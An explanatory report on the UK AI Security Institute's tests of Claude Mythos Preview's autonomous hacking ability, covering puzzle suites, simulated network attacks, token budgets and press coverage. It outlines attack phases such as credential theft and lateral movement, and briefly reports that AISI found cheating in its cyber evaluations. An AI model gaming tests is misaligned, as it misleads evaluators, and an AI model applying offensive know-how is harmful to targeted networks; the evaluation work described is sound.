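# The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

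## What is Claude Mythos Preview, and why did a government institute test it?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. The US company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but released it only to about fifty organisations, largely because it was so good at breaking into software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had tested an early version before the announcement and published its results later in April. The model was the first to take over a small simulated company network without human help, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts and nobody was defending the network. In May AISI reported that a newer version did better.

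### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic's claims concerned two skills, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its makers never intended. For example, a login form might reserve memory for 20 characters but accept 2,000, so that the extra characters overwrite other parts of the computer's memory. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of such a flaw, such as an oversized entry whose extra characters run as the attacker's commands. An attacker needs both skills, and Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), warned readers of Anthropic's announcement not to conflate them, because a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

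In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Over a few weeks, it said, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It described three examples that the developers had since fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library used in many other programs, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete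 control of the machine.

Some of these examples are more alarming than others. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the same work, judged that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. It reported that the bigger change was in the ability to build exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway on 29 more.

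Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the model, reports that the Firefox trials ran without the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack, and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The 181 successes therefore measure how reliably the model could carry out a difficult step, not how many ways it found into a real browser. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors.

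Carlini and colleagues attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking model. People without security expertise could also use the skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take control of a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

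### Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded by giving defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source code before models of similar strength became widely available. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

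The terms of access limited partners to cybersecurity work. Automated monitors flagged possible misuse, but Anthropic chose not to block the flagged requests, because a defender checking whether a flaw is dangerous often has to ask for the same thing as an attacker. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then join these into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers from such models in the long run, as they had from earlier automated testing tools. But they thought attackers could gain more in the short run if AI companies released models carelessly. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and stated in the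 system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's standing rules on dangerous capabilities, had not required this.

Anthropic released a somewhat stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. In October it announced that Glasswing members would move into a wider programme that gives vetted security professionals three tiers of access.

### How a language model attacks a computer

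A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it has to work as an AI agent, which pursues a goal by taking actions, looking at the results and deciding what to do next. An agent looking for a flaw in a program will read the code, guess where the flaw is, run the program to check, and try elsewhere if the guess was wrong.

A scaffold is the software that makes this possible. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps the loop going. In the trials that Carlini and colleagues describe, the scaffold was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet connection and, in a paragraph of instructions, essentially asked the model to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once and pointed each at a different file, starting with the files the model had rated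 most likely to contain something interesting. Another copy of the model then read each bug report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

These costs depend on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For example, "cybersecurity" might be split into two tokens, "cyber" and "security". Once the free usage ran out, Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. An agent with a larger token allowance can try more things before it has to stop, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the allowance. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on its simulated networks.

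### AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and dates its launch to the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the UK government gave it its present name and a stronger focus on security. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when it tested Mythos. Under the *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, the UK government divided that department's functions among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

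AISI is large for a body of its kind, and reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Besides hacking, it studies, among other things, whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and whether their safeguards can withstand misuse. It has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with self-contained hacking puzzles, and later with simulated networks in which an attacker must link many steps. It changed its tests each time because models were outgrowing the old ones. In its April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI said that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

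AISI measures what models can do, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's national technical authority for cyber security, advises companies on how to protect themselves. According to AISI's May report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute tracks the rate of progress to help government prepare, and works with bodies such as the NCSC, which publish the advice. Shortly before the Mythos results came out, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced an article written jointly with the NCSC on how defenders could use the same technology.

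### Testing before release

In pre-release testing, outside testers examine a model while the developer can still change the model, its safeguards or its plans for who may use it. Mythos Preview had no public launch, so "release" here means the handover to Glasswing partners. Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers involving hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and loss of human control. It used their findings in its own risk assessment. The system card summarises outside hacking tests without naming the tester, but the summary closely matches what AISI later published.

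A model tested early may not be finished. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, as training goes on. For example, the checkpoint that Anthropic opened to its own staff on 24 February 2026 came before the one it gave to partners in April. AISI's April results come from an early checkpoint. AISI obtained the partners' newer and stronger checkpoint only after its first round of tests, and its May results come from that one. Epoch AI found that some of the public argument about the model came from people comparing different checkpoints under one name.

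### Why an outside test mattered

Officials had to respond to Anthropic's announcement before they could check its claims. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the NCSC began urgent talks within days about the risk to banks. Critics accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. At that point nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic, which would profit if people believed its model was exceptionally powerful.

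Outsiders also could not see much of that evidence. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic said it had found were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from documents Anthropic was keeping private. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Once a document is released, anyone can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it in April and has not changed it since, but until then the hash does not help outsiders judge how serious the flaw is.

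The count of thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors working for Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The full count is reliable only if the unreviewed reports were about as accurate.

Standard tests could not settle the matter either. Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and it solved every one in all ten attempts, so the results could not show how far ahead of other models it was. This was one reason Anthropic turned to hunting for unknown flaws in real software, where a model cannot have memorised the answer because nobody had noticed the problem. But outsiders without the model could not repeat the hunt, and there were no results from other companies' models to compare it with.

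AISI could supply some of what was missing. It had run the same tests on models from several companies, had built its simulated networks itself, and had no product to sell. Some of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it relies on AI companies for early access to their models, but its income did not depend on how Mythos Preview scored.

AISI tested how well the model could hack, rather than auditing Anthropic's list of flaws in operating systems and browsers. It set the model hacking puzzles and placed it inside simulated networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, to see whether it could get from a first foothold to full control. A good score supports Anthropic's broader claim that the model could carry out attacks by itself, but is little evidence for or against the claim about thousands of unknown flaws.

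Even so, the British government cited AISI's evaluation the week after Anthropic's announcement, in an open letter urging companies to strengthen their defences, as The Record reported in *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, told The Record that AISI had brought "much needed rigorous realism to the frenzy". He meant both that AI hacking ability was growing faster than people had thought and that AISI had been plain about what its tests left out.

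### The main AISI publications

- April 2026: *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI gives results for the early checkpoint, including the first completion by any model of its simulated attack on a company network, and advises organisations to attend to security basics.
- May 2026: *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI estimates how quickly hacking ability is growing, and reports that the newer checkpoint has completed both of its simulated networks.
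- 1 December 2026: *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. AISI reports that two OpenAI models have taken over a harder simulated network, one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped to review the security design of that network, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

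## How does AISI measure whether a model can hack?

AISI uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a model breaks into a small, self-contained system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, it must link many steps to reach a goal. In both, the model works without human help. Its score depends heavily on its token budget, which is the most text it may process in one attempt. AISI has found that a small budget can make a recent model seem much less capable than it is.

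### Hacking puzzles

A flag is a string of characters hidden on a vulnerable server. A model that submits the right string has normally broken in, and a program can check the string instantly, so puzzles with flags are easy to mark. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI chose automatic tests early on because it often has only a short time with a new model before release.

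AISI adapted some of its puzzles from public competitions and commissioned others. It can judge how hard the public puzzles are from records of how far many earlier players got. But players also post their solutions online, where a model can learn them in training. To judge how hard the private puzzles it commissioned are, AISI has to find people to try them.

AISI calls the collection its narrow cyber suite, and it had 47 tasks in late 2024. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), describes a version with 71. The tasks cover common attacking skills such as web exploitation (breaking in through a website), cryptography (here, defeating badly used encryption) and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI acknowledges that the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack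 needs.

AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, equates apprentice level with less than a year of experience and expert level with ten years or more.

A model does not act the same way every time, so AISI runs each task several times and averages the results. In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per run on the two lower tiers. It ran older models ten times on each of these tasks and newer ones, from GPT-5 onwards, five times. On the practitioner and expert tiers, every model had five runs of up to 50 million tokens. Scores on these tiers are not directly comparable with scores on the lower two, because the token budget was twenty times as large. Five runs give only a rough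 success rate for a single task, since each run changes the rate by 20 percentage points, but the average over a whole tier is steadier.

AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is a tight limit. It still uses that limit across the whole suite when it estimates how fast hacking ability is growing, and it uses a simple scaffold, so that it can compare results over several years. In an experiment in the Trends Report, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of practice tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. To solve a quarter of the tasks, the model then needed only about 13% of the tokens it had needed with an ordinary scaffold. A determined attacker could make similar improvements, so scores from a simple scaffold probably understate what that attacker could do with the same model.

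### Why AISI moved from puzzles to networks

By February 2025 AISI was putting most of its new effort into ranges. Ghanem gave several reasons. Most puzzles run only on Linux servers, while company networks also contain Windows machines. A typical puzzle has few false trails and at most a handful of machines, each of which can reach all the others, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Designers leave out long searches because competition players would find them dull, but Ghanem thought the important differences between people and models probably lay in this dull work. And finding a string does not show that an attacker could achieve a real effect, such as copying data out of a network unnoticed.

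Designers could fix each of these faults in a puzzle, but AISI preferred to build networks from scratch. The ranges already on the market did not meet its needs because most were built to train people and steered the player towards one particular weakness, while others suited the AI systems of the early 2020s. Ghanem suspected that realistic ranges were rare because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

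AISI runs many virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on a few powerful servers. This lets its engineers mix operating systems, safely install software with known flaws and control which machines can reach which others. They can also plant clues around the network, such as a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is laid out.

A network of this kind is harder than a set of separate puzzles. Someone solving a puzzle knows that it contains a weakness worth attacking. In a network, the attacker has to choose where to look, give up on dead ends, and recognise much later that something found on one machine is useful on another.

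Small error rates also compound over a long chain. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with only one try at each, would complete a 32-step chain in about 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%. In real attempts, the model can try again, which improves its chances, but much then depends on whether it notices its mistakes and recovers from them.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

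The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The attacker's final objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues list the main phases:

- reconnaissance, which means finding out what is on the network
- exploitation, or using a flaw to break into a machine
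- credential theft, which means obtaining passwords or other proofs of identity
- lateral movement from one machine to another
- reverse engineering of software found along the way
- establishing further access, so that the attack can continue.

Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has fewer steps than The Last Ones but is not easier, and models solved The Last Ones first. Part of the attack goes through ordinary office-style computer systems, so a model can fail before it reaches the industrial equipment. A low score is therefore weak evidence about how well a model could attack such equipment.

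Both ranges start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. Ghanem explained that attackers have many ways to get in, and AISI was more interested in what a model could do next. A full solve therefore isn't evidence that the model could have broken in by itself, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password. The networks also had no active defenders, although Ghanem had said that avoiding detection was probably the first skill he would want to check.

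### What happens in one attempt

The model starts with instructions, a goal and a machine to attack from. For The Last Ones, this machine has the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. The scaffold adds each of the model's commands and its result to a history, which the model reads before it acts again. This is the usual agent loop, and it continues until the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

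For example, the model might list the other machines it can reach and find three. It tries to log in to one with a password it found earlier and is refused. After reading the refusal, it tries the next machine and gets in. In AISI's tests, the model is told whether it has completed the whole task but gets no hints about partial progress.

The history soon becomes too long for the model to take in at once. The limit, called the context window, is 200,000 tokens for some of the models that AISI has tested, and a budget of 100 million tokens is 500 times that. When the history nears the limit, the scaffold has the model summarize the older part and replaces that part with the summary, which testers call compaction. In McFadyen and colleagues' parallel tests on subjects other than hacking, this happened whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Compaction lets the model carry on for much longer,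 but the model may lose a detail that the summary left out.

The loop is also why budgets run to tens of millions of tokens. AISI counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and the model rereads the current history before each action. With a history of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million lasts about a thousand actions.

### How AISI scores an attempt

AISI scores each puzzle as solved or unsolved. It can score a range by the average number of steps the model completed per attempt and by the number of full solves, meaning attempts in which the model completed the whole chain. In April, AISI gave Mythos Preview and its closest rivals ten attempts each on The Last Ones.

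The average number of steps completed and the number of full solves can give different pictures of a model's ability. A model that stops after step 16 in every attempt has the same average as one that completes all 32 steps in half its attempts and none in the rest, but only the second ever takes over the network. The average is more useful for comparing weaker models, none of which finish, while full solves matter more to anyone worried about a real attack.

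Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes twice as many is not necessarily twice as good. The Trends Report describes a range with nine flags, each rated for difficulty. Models got better at reaching the easiest of the first three flags but seldom reached the other two, even though AISI tested each flag separately.

Automatic marking also fails to show how the model got the right answer. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some successes may therefore not reflect the skill a task was meant to test, and someone has to read the records of the attempts to find out.

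### The experiment with larger budgets

To keep costs down, testers limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. For years this had little effect on results, because a model that had not solved a task early on rarely solved it later. It would lose track of what it had done or fail to recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that extra tokens now help more.

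AISI ran the experiment with Irregular, a firm that also tests the hacking ability of AI models. Each gave some of its own private tasks to models released before November 2025 and to models released during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is roughly one pass through the loop. Both used compaction or something similar. They measured how the share of successful attempts grew as the budget increased.

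Larger budgets helped both groups of models, and they helped the newer ones more. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as testers usually allowed. In AISI's half of the experiment, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here *b* is the gain from one doubling, and *a* sets the starting level. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds between 5 and 6 percentage points. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens would raise the success rate as much as going from 25 to 50 million, although the second increase takes more than twelve times as many extra tokens. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since no success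 rate can pass 100%.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

The main finding is well supported, because two organisations reached it with different tasks and different kinds of limit. The exact numbers are less certain, because AISI says it had enough runs to show that larger budgets help but too few to measure success rates precisely. AISI also could not fully separate the effect of better models from that of the scaffold, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

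AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with the 50 million limit, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few came close to $100. Testing gets expensive when runs are repeated. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model.

### Cost per success

An attacker can also repeat attempts, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it looks. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $100 on average.

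Irregular gives two real examples. On a task about misused encryption, a leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224 on average. On a harder task, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in about 4.2% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum. Irregular argues that testers should treat such tasks as practically solved.

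The measure also helps testers choose a token budget. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so testers use many tokens for each success. As the budget grows, the number of tokens per success falls, then rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a dead end. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks. The budget at the low point uses the fewest tokens per success, but a larger one may reveal tasks that the model can solve only with many more tokens.

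Cost per success is a useful measure for a criminal who can try hundreds of targets and needs only a few attacks to succeed. It is much less useful for judging an attack on one closely watched system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to close the way in. Prices also change quickly, so Irregular suggests reporting the number of tokens along with the cost in dollars.

### What more tokens do on The Last Ones

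McFadyen and colleagues studied the same question on a larger scale. They tested six models on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added AISI's earlier results for ten models on the CTF suite and five on The Last Ones. For each model, they plotted how its score rose with the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the token budget runs out, the final score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

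On the CTF suite, all ten models' scores were still rising when the token budget reached 50 million. Newer models solved more tasks, especially hard ones, and did so more consistently and with fewer tokens. But on a demanding software engineering test, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this and related work, suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

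If the curve of score against budget keeps rising, testers have no obvious budget at which to report a score. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, notes that testers commonly report the score at the point where the curve flattens, which is impossible if it never does. Testers could instead choose a target score and report the budget needed to reach it.

The budget matters even more on The Last Ones. No model that AISI tested completed the range with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no full solves. More generally, in AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. Doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by roughly 1.6 to 2. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes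 billions. These figures vary a lot, but they imply that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

By the end of the 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still making progress on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had probably reached the limit of its ability. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was the newest model and the version used for AISI's May report, had levelled off at a high score that was still short of the maximum. In April, the early checkpoint had still been improving at 100 million tokens.

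McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if, at the end of the budget, it is rising by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Between 50 and 100 million tokens, that allows a rise of 0.3 points. With five runs per model, one extra step in one run would have raised the average by 0.6 points. The newer checkpoint's curve was level, so by the halfway point each of its runs must have either finished or got stuck. In May, AISI had expected scores on its ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. Five runs are too few to rule that out.

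## What did the April 2026 tests find?

On 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than any model it had tested before. Its lead was small or absent on the easier puzzles and clearest on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, which it took over in three of ten attempts. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. All these results come from an early checkpoint of the model.

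### Scores on the hacking puzzles

On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI gave the scores for the other tiers only in charts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the charts show about 95% on technical non-expert tasks, 85% on apprentice tasks and 93% on practitioner tasks. The model probably did better on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice ones because the two upper tiers had a much larger token budget.

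The 73% is an average success rate over repeated runs, not the share of tasks the model can solve. A model that solved every task in about three runs out of four would get this score, as would one that always solved about three-quarters of the tasks and never the rest. The first model would be much more useful to an attacker who can retry. CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with* and Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* both reported the figure as a share of tasks.

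In July, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) reported a slightly lower success rate for the model on expert tasks, 68.6%, in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. They used data that AISI had published on 30 April and did not explain the difference. AISI may have changed the set of tasks or repeated some runs. A shift of four points does not alter the April finding, but it means that a lead of two or three points on expert tasks would be weak evidence that one model was better than another.

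On the two lower tiers, The Decoder placed Mythos Preview level with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Those tiers were nearly saturated, with the best models scoring so close to the maximum that a more capable model had little room to score higher. So the tie is weak evidence that the models were equally capable.

AISI reported "continued improvement" on the puzzles and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. Part of this difference comes from the tests themselves, since The Last Ones left far more room for a better model to outscore earlier ones. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* repeated a second-hand summary that AISI had found the model broadly comparable to its peers on single tasks but better at chaining steps together. That is fair for the lower tiers but understates the result on the expert tier, where Mythos Preview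 scored higher than any earlier model.

### Three full solves and an average of 22 steps

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. No model before Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps.

The seven failed attempts ended, on average, a little past the halfway point. An average of 22 steps over ten attempts amounts to about 220 steps. The three complete takeovers account for 96 of them, which leaves about 124 for the seven failures, or roughly 18 each.

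Those failed attempts got only about two steps further on average than Opus 4.6 did, so most of the six-step lead came from the three attempts that finished. The models are further apart than the two-step gap suggests, because that comparison leaves out Mythos Preview's three best attempts but keeps all of Opus 4.6's.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model would succeed. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The number of full solves alone is also weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten by chance. The higher average in the failed attempts makes chance a less likely explanation.

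### Steps against tokens

AISI also plotted the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. Mythos Preview's average was still rising when the attempts ended at 100 million tokens, by which point it had reached 22 steps. AISI expected this checkpoint to do better with a larger token budget.

The chart has a logarithmic scale, so even when the line climbs steadily, each further step takes more tokens than the last, much as on the puzzles.

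Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that an attack using 100 million tokens would cost between $5,000 and $10,000 at Mythos Preview's prices. With three successes in ten attempts, each takeover would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. The estimate is probably too high. It implies that the model wrote at least a quarter of the tokens, but an agent that rereads its history before every action reads far more than it writes. If the model wrote almost none of the tokens, an attempt would cost about $2,500 and a takeover a little over $8,000. Attempts that succeed before using all 100 million tokens would cost even less.

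### Unequal numbers of attempts

AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so their results can be compared like for like. It had given the other models fewer attempts beyond 10 million tokens. The curves for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex average 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that. The curve for GPT-5.3-Codex averages ten attempts up to 10 million tokens and five beyond. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, had ten attempts each and stopped at 10 million tokens.

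An average of five attempts varies more by chance than an average of ten, and a curve can jump or dip at 10 million tokens because some attempts drop out of the average there. Five attempts are also more likely to miss an occasional success. A model that could finish The Last Ones 30% of the time would fail all five attempts about 17% of the time, but all ten only about 3% of the time. The evidence that Mythos Preview was the first model able to finish is therefore stronger in comparison with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.3-Codex.

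The shaded band around each curve runs from the worst attempt to the best, so it tends to widen as testers add attempts and is not a margin of error. Cutting off the two oldest models early probably made little difference, since models of that generation gained little from larger budgets.

### The failure on Cooling Tower

Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-style part of Cooling Tower. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI did not report the number of attempts or how many of the seven steps the model completed.

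This result was inconclusive about the model's skill with industrial controls. Quinn called it a false negative, but that would be right only if the model had the skill and the test missed it, which nobody could tell in April. Quinn argued more convincingly that the failure suggested gaps in the skills needed to get through complex networks. The model took over a 32-step company network but could not get past the ordinary computers in a 7-step range, so success on one simulated network did not guarantee success on another, even against familiar kinds of machine.

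### What AISI concluded

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided the attacker already had access to the network. It also noted that it had explicitly directed the model to attack.

These conditions follow from how AISI set up the test. "Weakly defended" if anything overstates the range's defences, because the range also lacked defensive tools and AISI did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI's May report more accurately called its ranges "undefended". Because the model was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it would attack anyone unprompted.

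The words "at least" make the conclusion a minimum. AISI had not found the most the model could do, so it did not claim that well-defended networks were safe from the model. It wrote that it could not "say for sure" either way.

### How the press and officials reported it

Before AISI's report came out, City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quoted the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's cyber range in full. Narayan later clarified that the range simulated a corporate network. The article did not mention that the model had failed in seven of ten attempts, or that nobody was defending the network.

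Several outlets covered the report carefully. The Decoder put "weakly defended" in its headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted the conclusion and the main caveats almost in full, but left out Cooling Tower. In The Record, Ciaran Martin compared the model to a football striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper but has not yet faced a great one.

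Other accounts left out some or all of the test conditions. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the word “unprecedented”, which AISI did not use in its report. The article mentioned that the model had instructions and access, but not that the network was small and had no defenders. The ministers' open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), mentioned none of the conditions.

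| Account | Weakly defended target | Access already gained | Model told to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The Record | Kept | Kept | Left out |
| CyberScoop | Kept | Left out | Left out |
| Computing | Left out | Kept | Kept |
| Quinn | Partly kept | Left out | Left out |
| Kendall and Jarvis | Left out | Left out | Left out |

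CyberScoop misreported several of the results. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in three of the ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, but CyberScoop reported an average of 24 steps in three of the ten. It also said the simulated attack began with initial access to the network, which AISI had skipped. The technical non-expert and apprentice tiers rate the difficulty of tasks, but CyberScoop took them for types of user and concluded that the model was narrowing the gap between amateur and mid-level hackers. AISI tested the model working alone, so the scores do not measure how much it would help a person at any level.

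Sceptical coverage also contained errors. Quinn wrote that no AI had completed expert-level tasks before Mythos Preview, which was about a year out of date. Quinn also wrote that the model worked much faster than a human, but AISI had only estimated how long a person would need and did not report how long the model took. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* described the model as "less effective" at more complex attacks. The model succeeded less often on The Last Ones than on expert puzzles, but a single attempt on The Last Ones involves about 20 hours of work for a human expert. The model stood out most from other models on this long attack.

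Officials disagreed about the size of the advance. Kendall and Jarvis, the technology secretary and the security minister, told businesses on 15 April that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. Six days later, Black (2026) wrote to operators of essential services on behalf of Ofcom, the communications regulator. That letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, described the model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, but also as a clear escalation. AISI used neither adverb in its report. "Incrementally" fits its puzzle results better, while "substantially" fits its results on The Last Ones better.

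## Why did the same model do better in May?

On 13 May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three in April. It had also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. The most likely reason is that AISI was testing a different version of the model. The April results came from an early checkpoint, and the May results came from the stronger one that Anthropic's partners had had access to since 7 April. Ten attempts per version are too few for the scores on The Last Ones to prove an improvement, but the other evidence also suggests one.

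### Two checkpoints under one name

In its April report, AISI identified the model only as Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, and did not mention checkpoints. Anthropic disclosed in its system card that unnamed outside testers had assessed "an early snapshot" of the model on cyber ranges. Readers had to combine the two documents to work out that AISI's figures were for an unfinished model.

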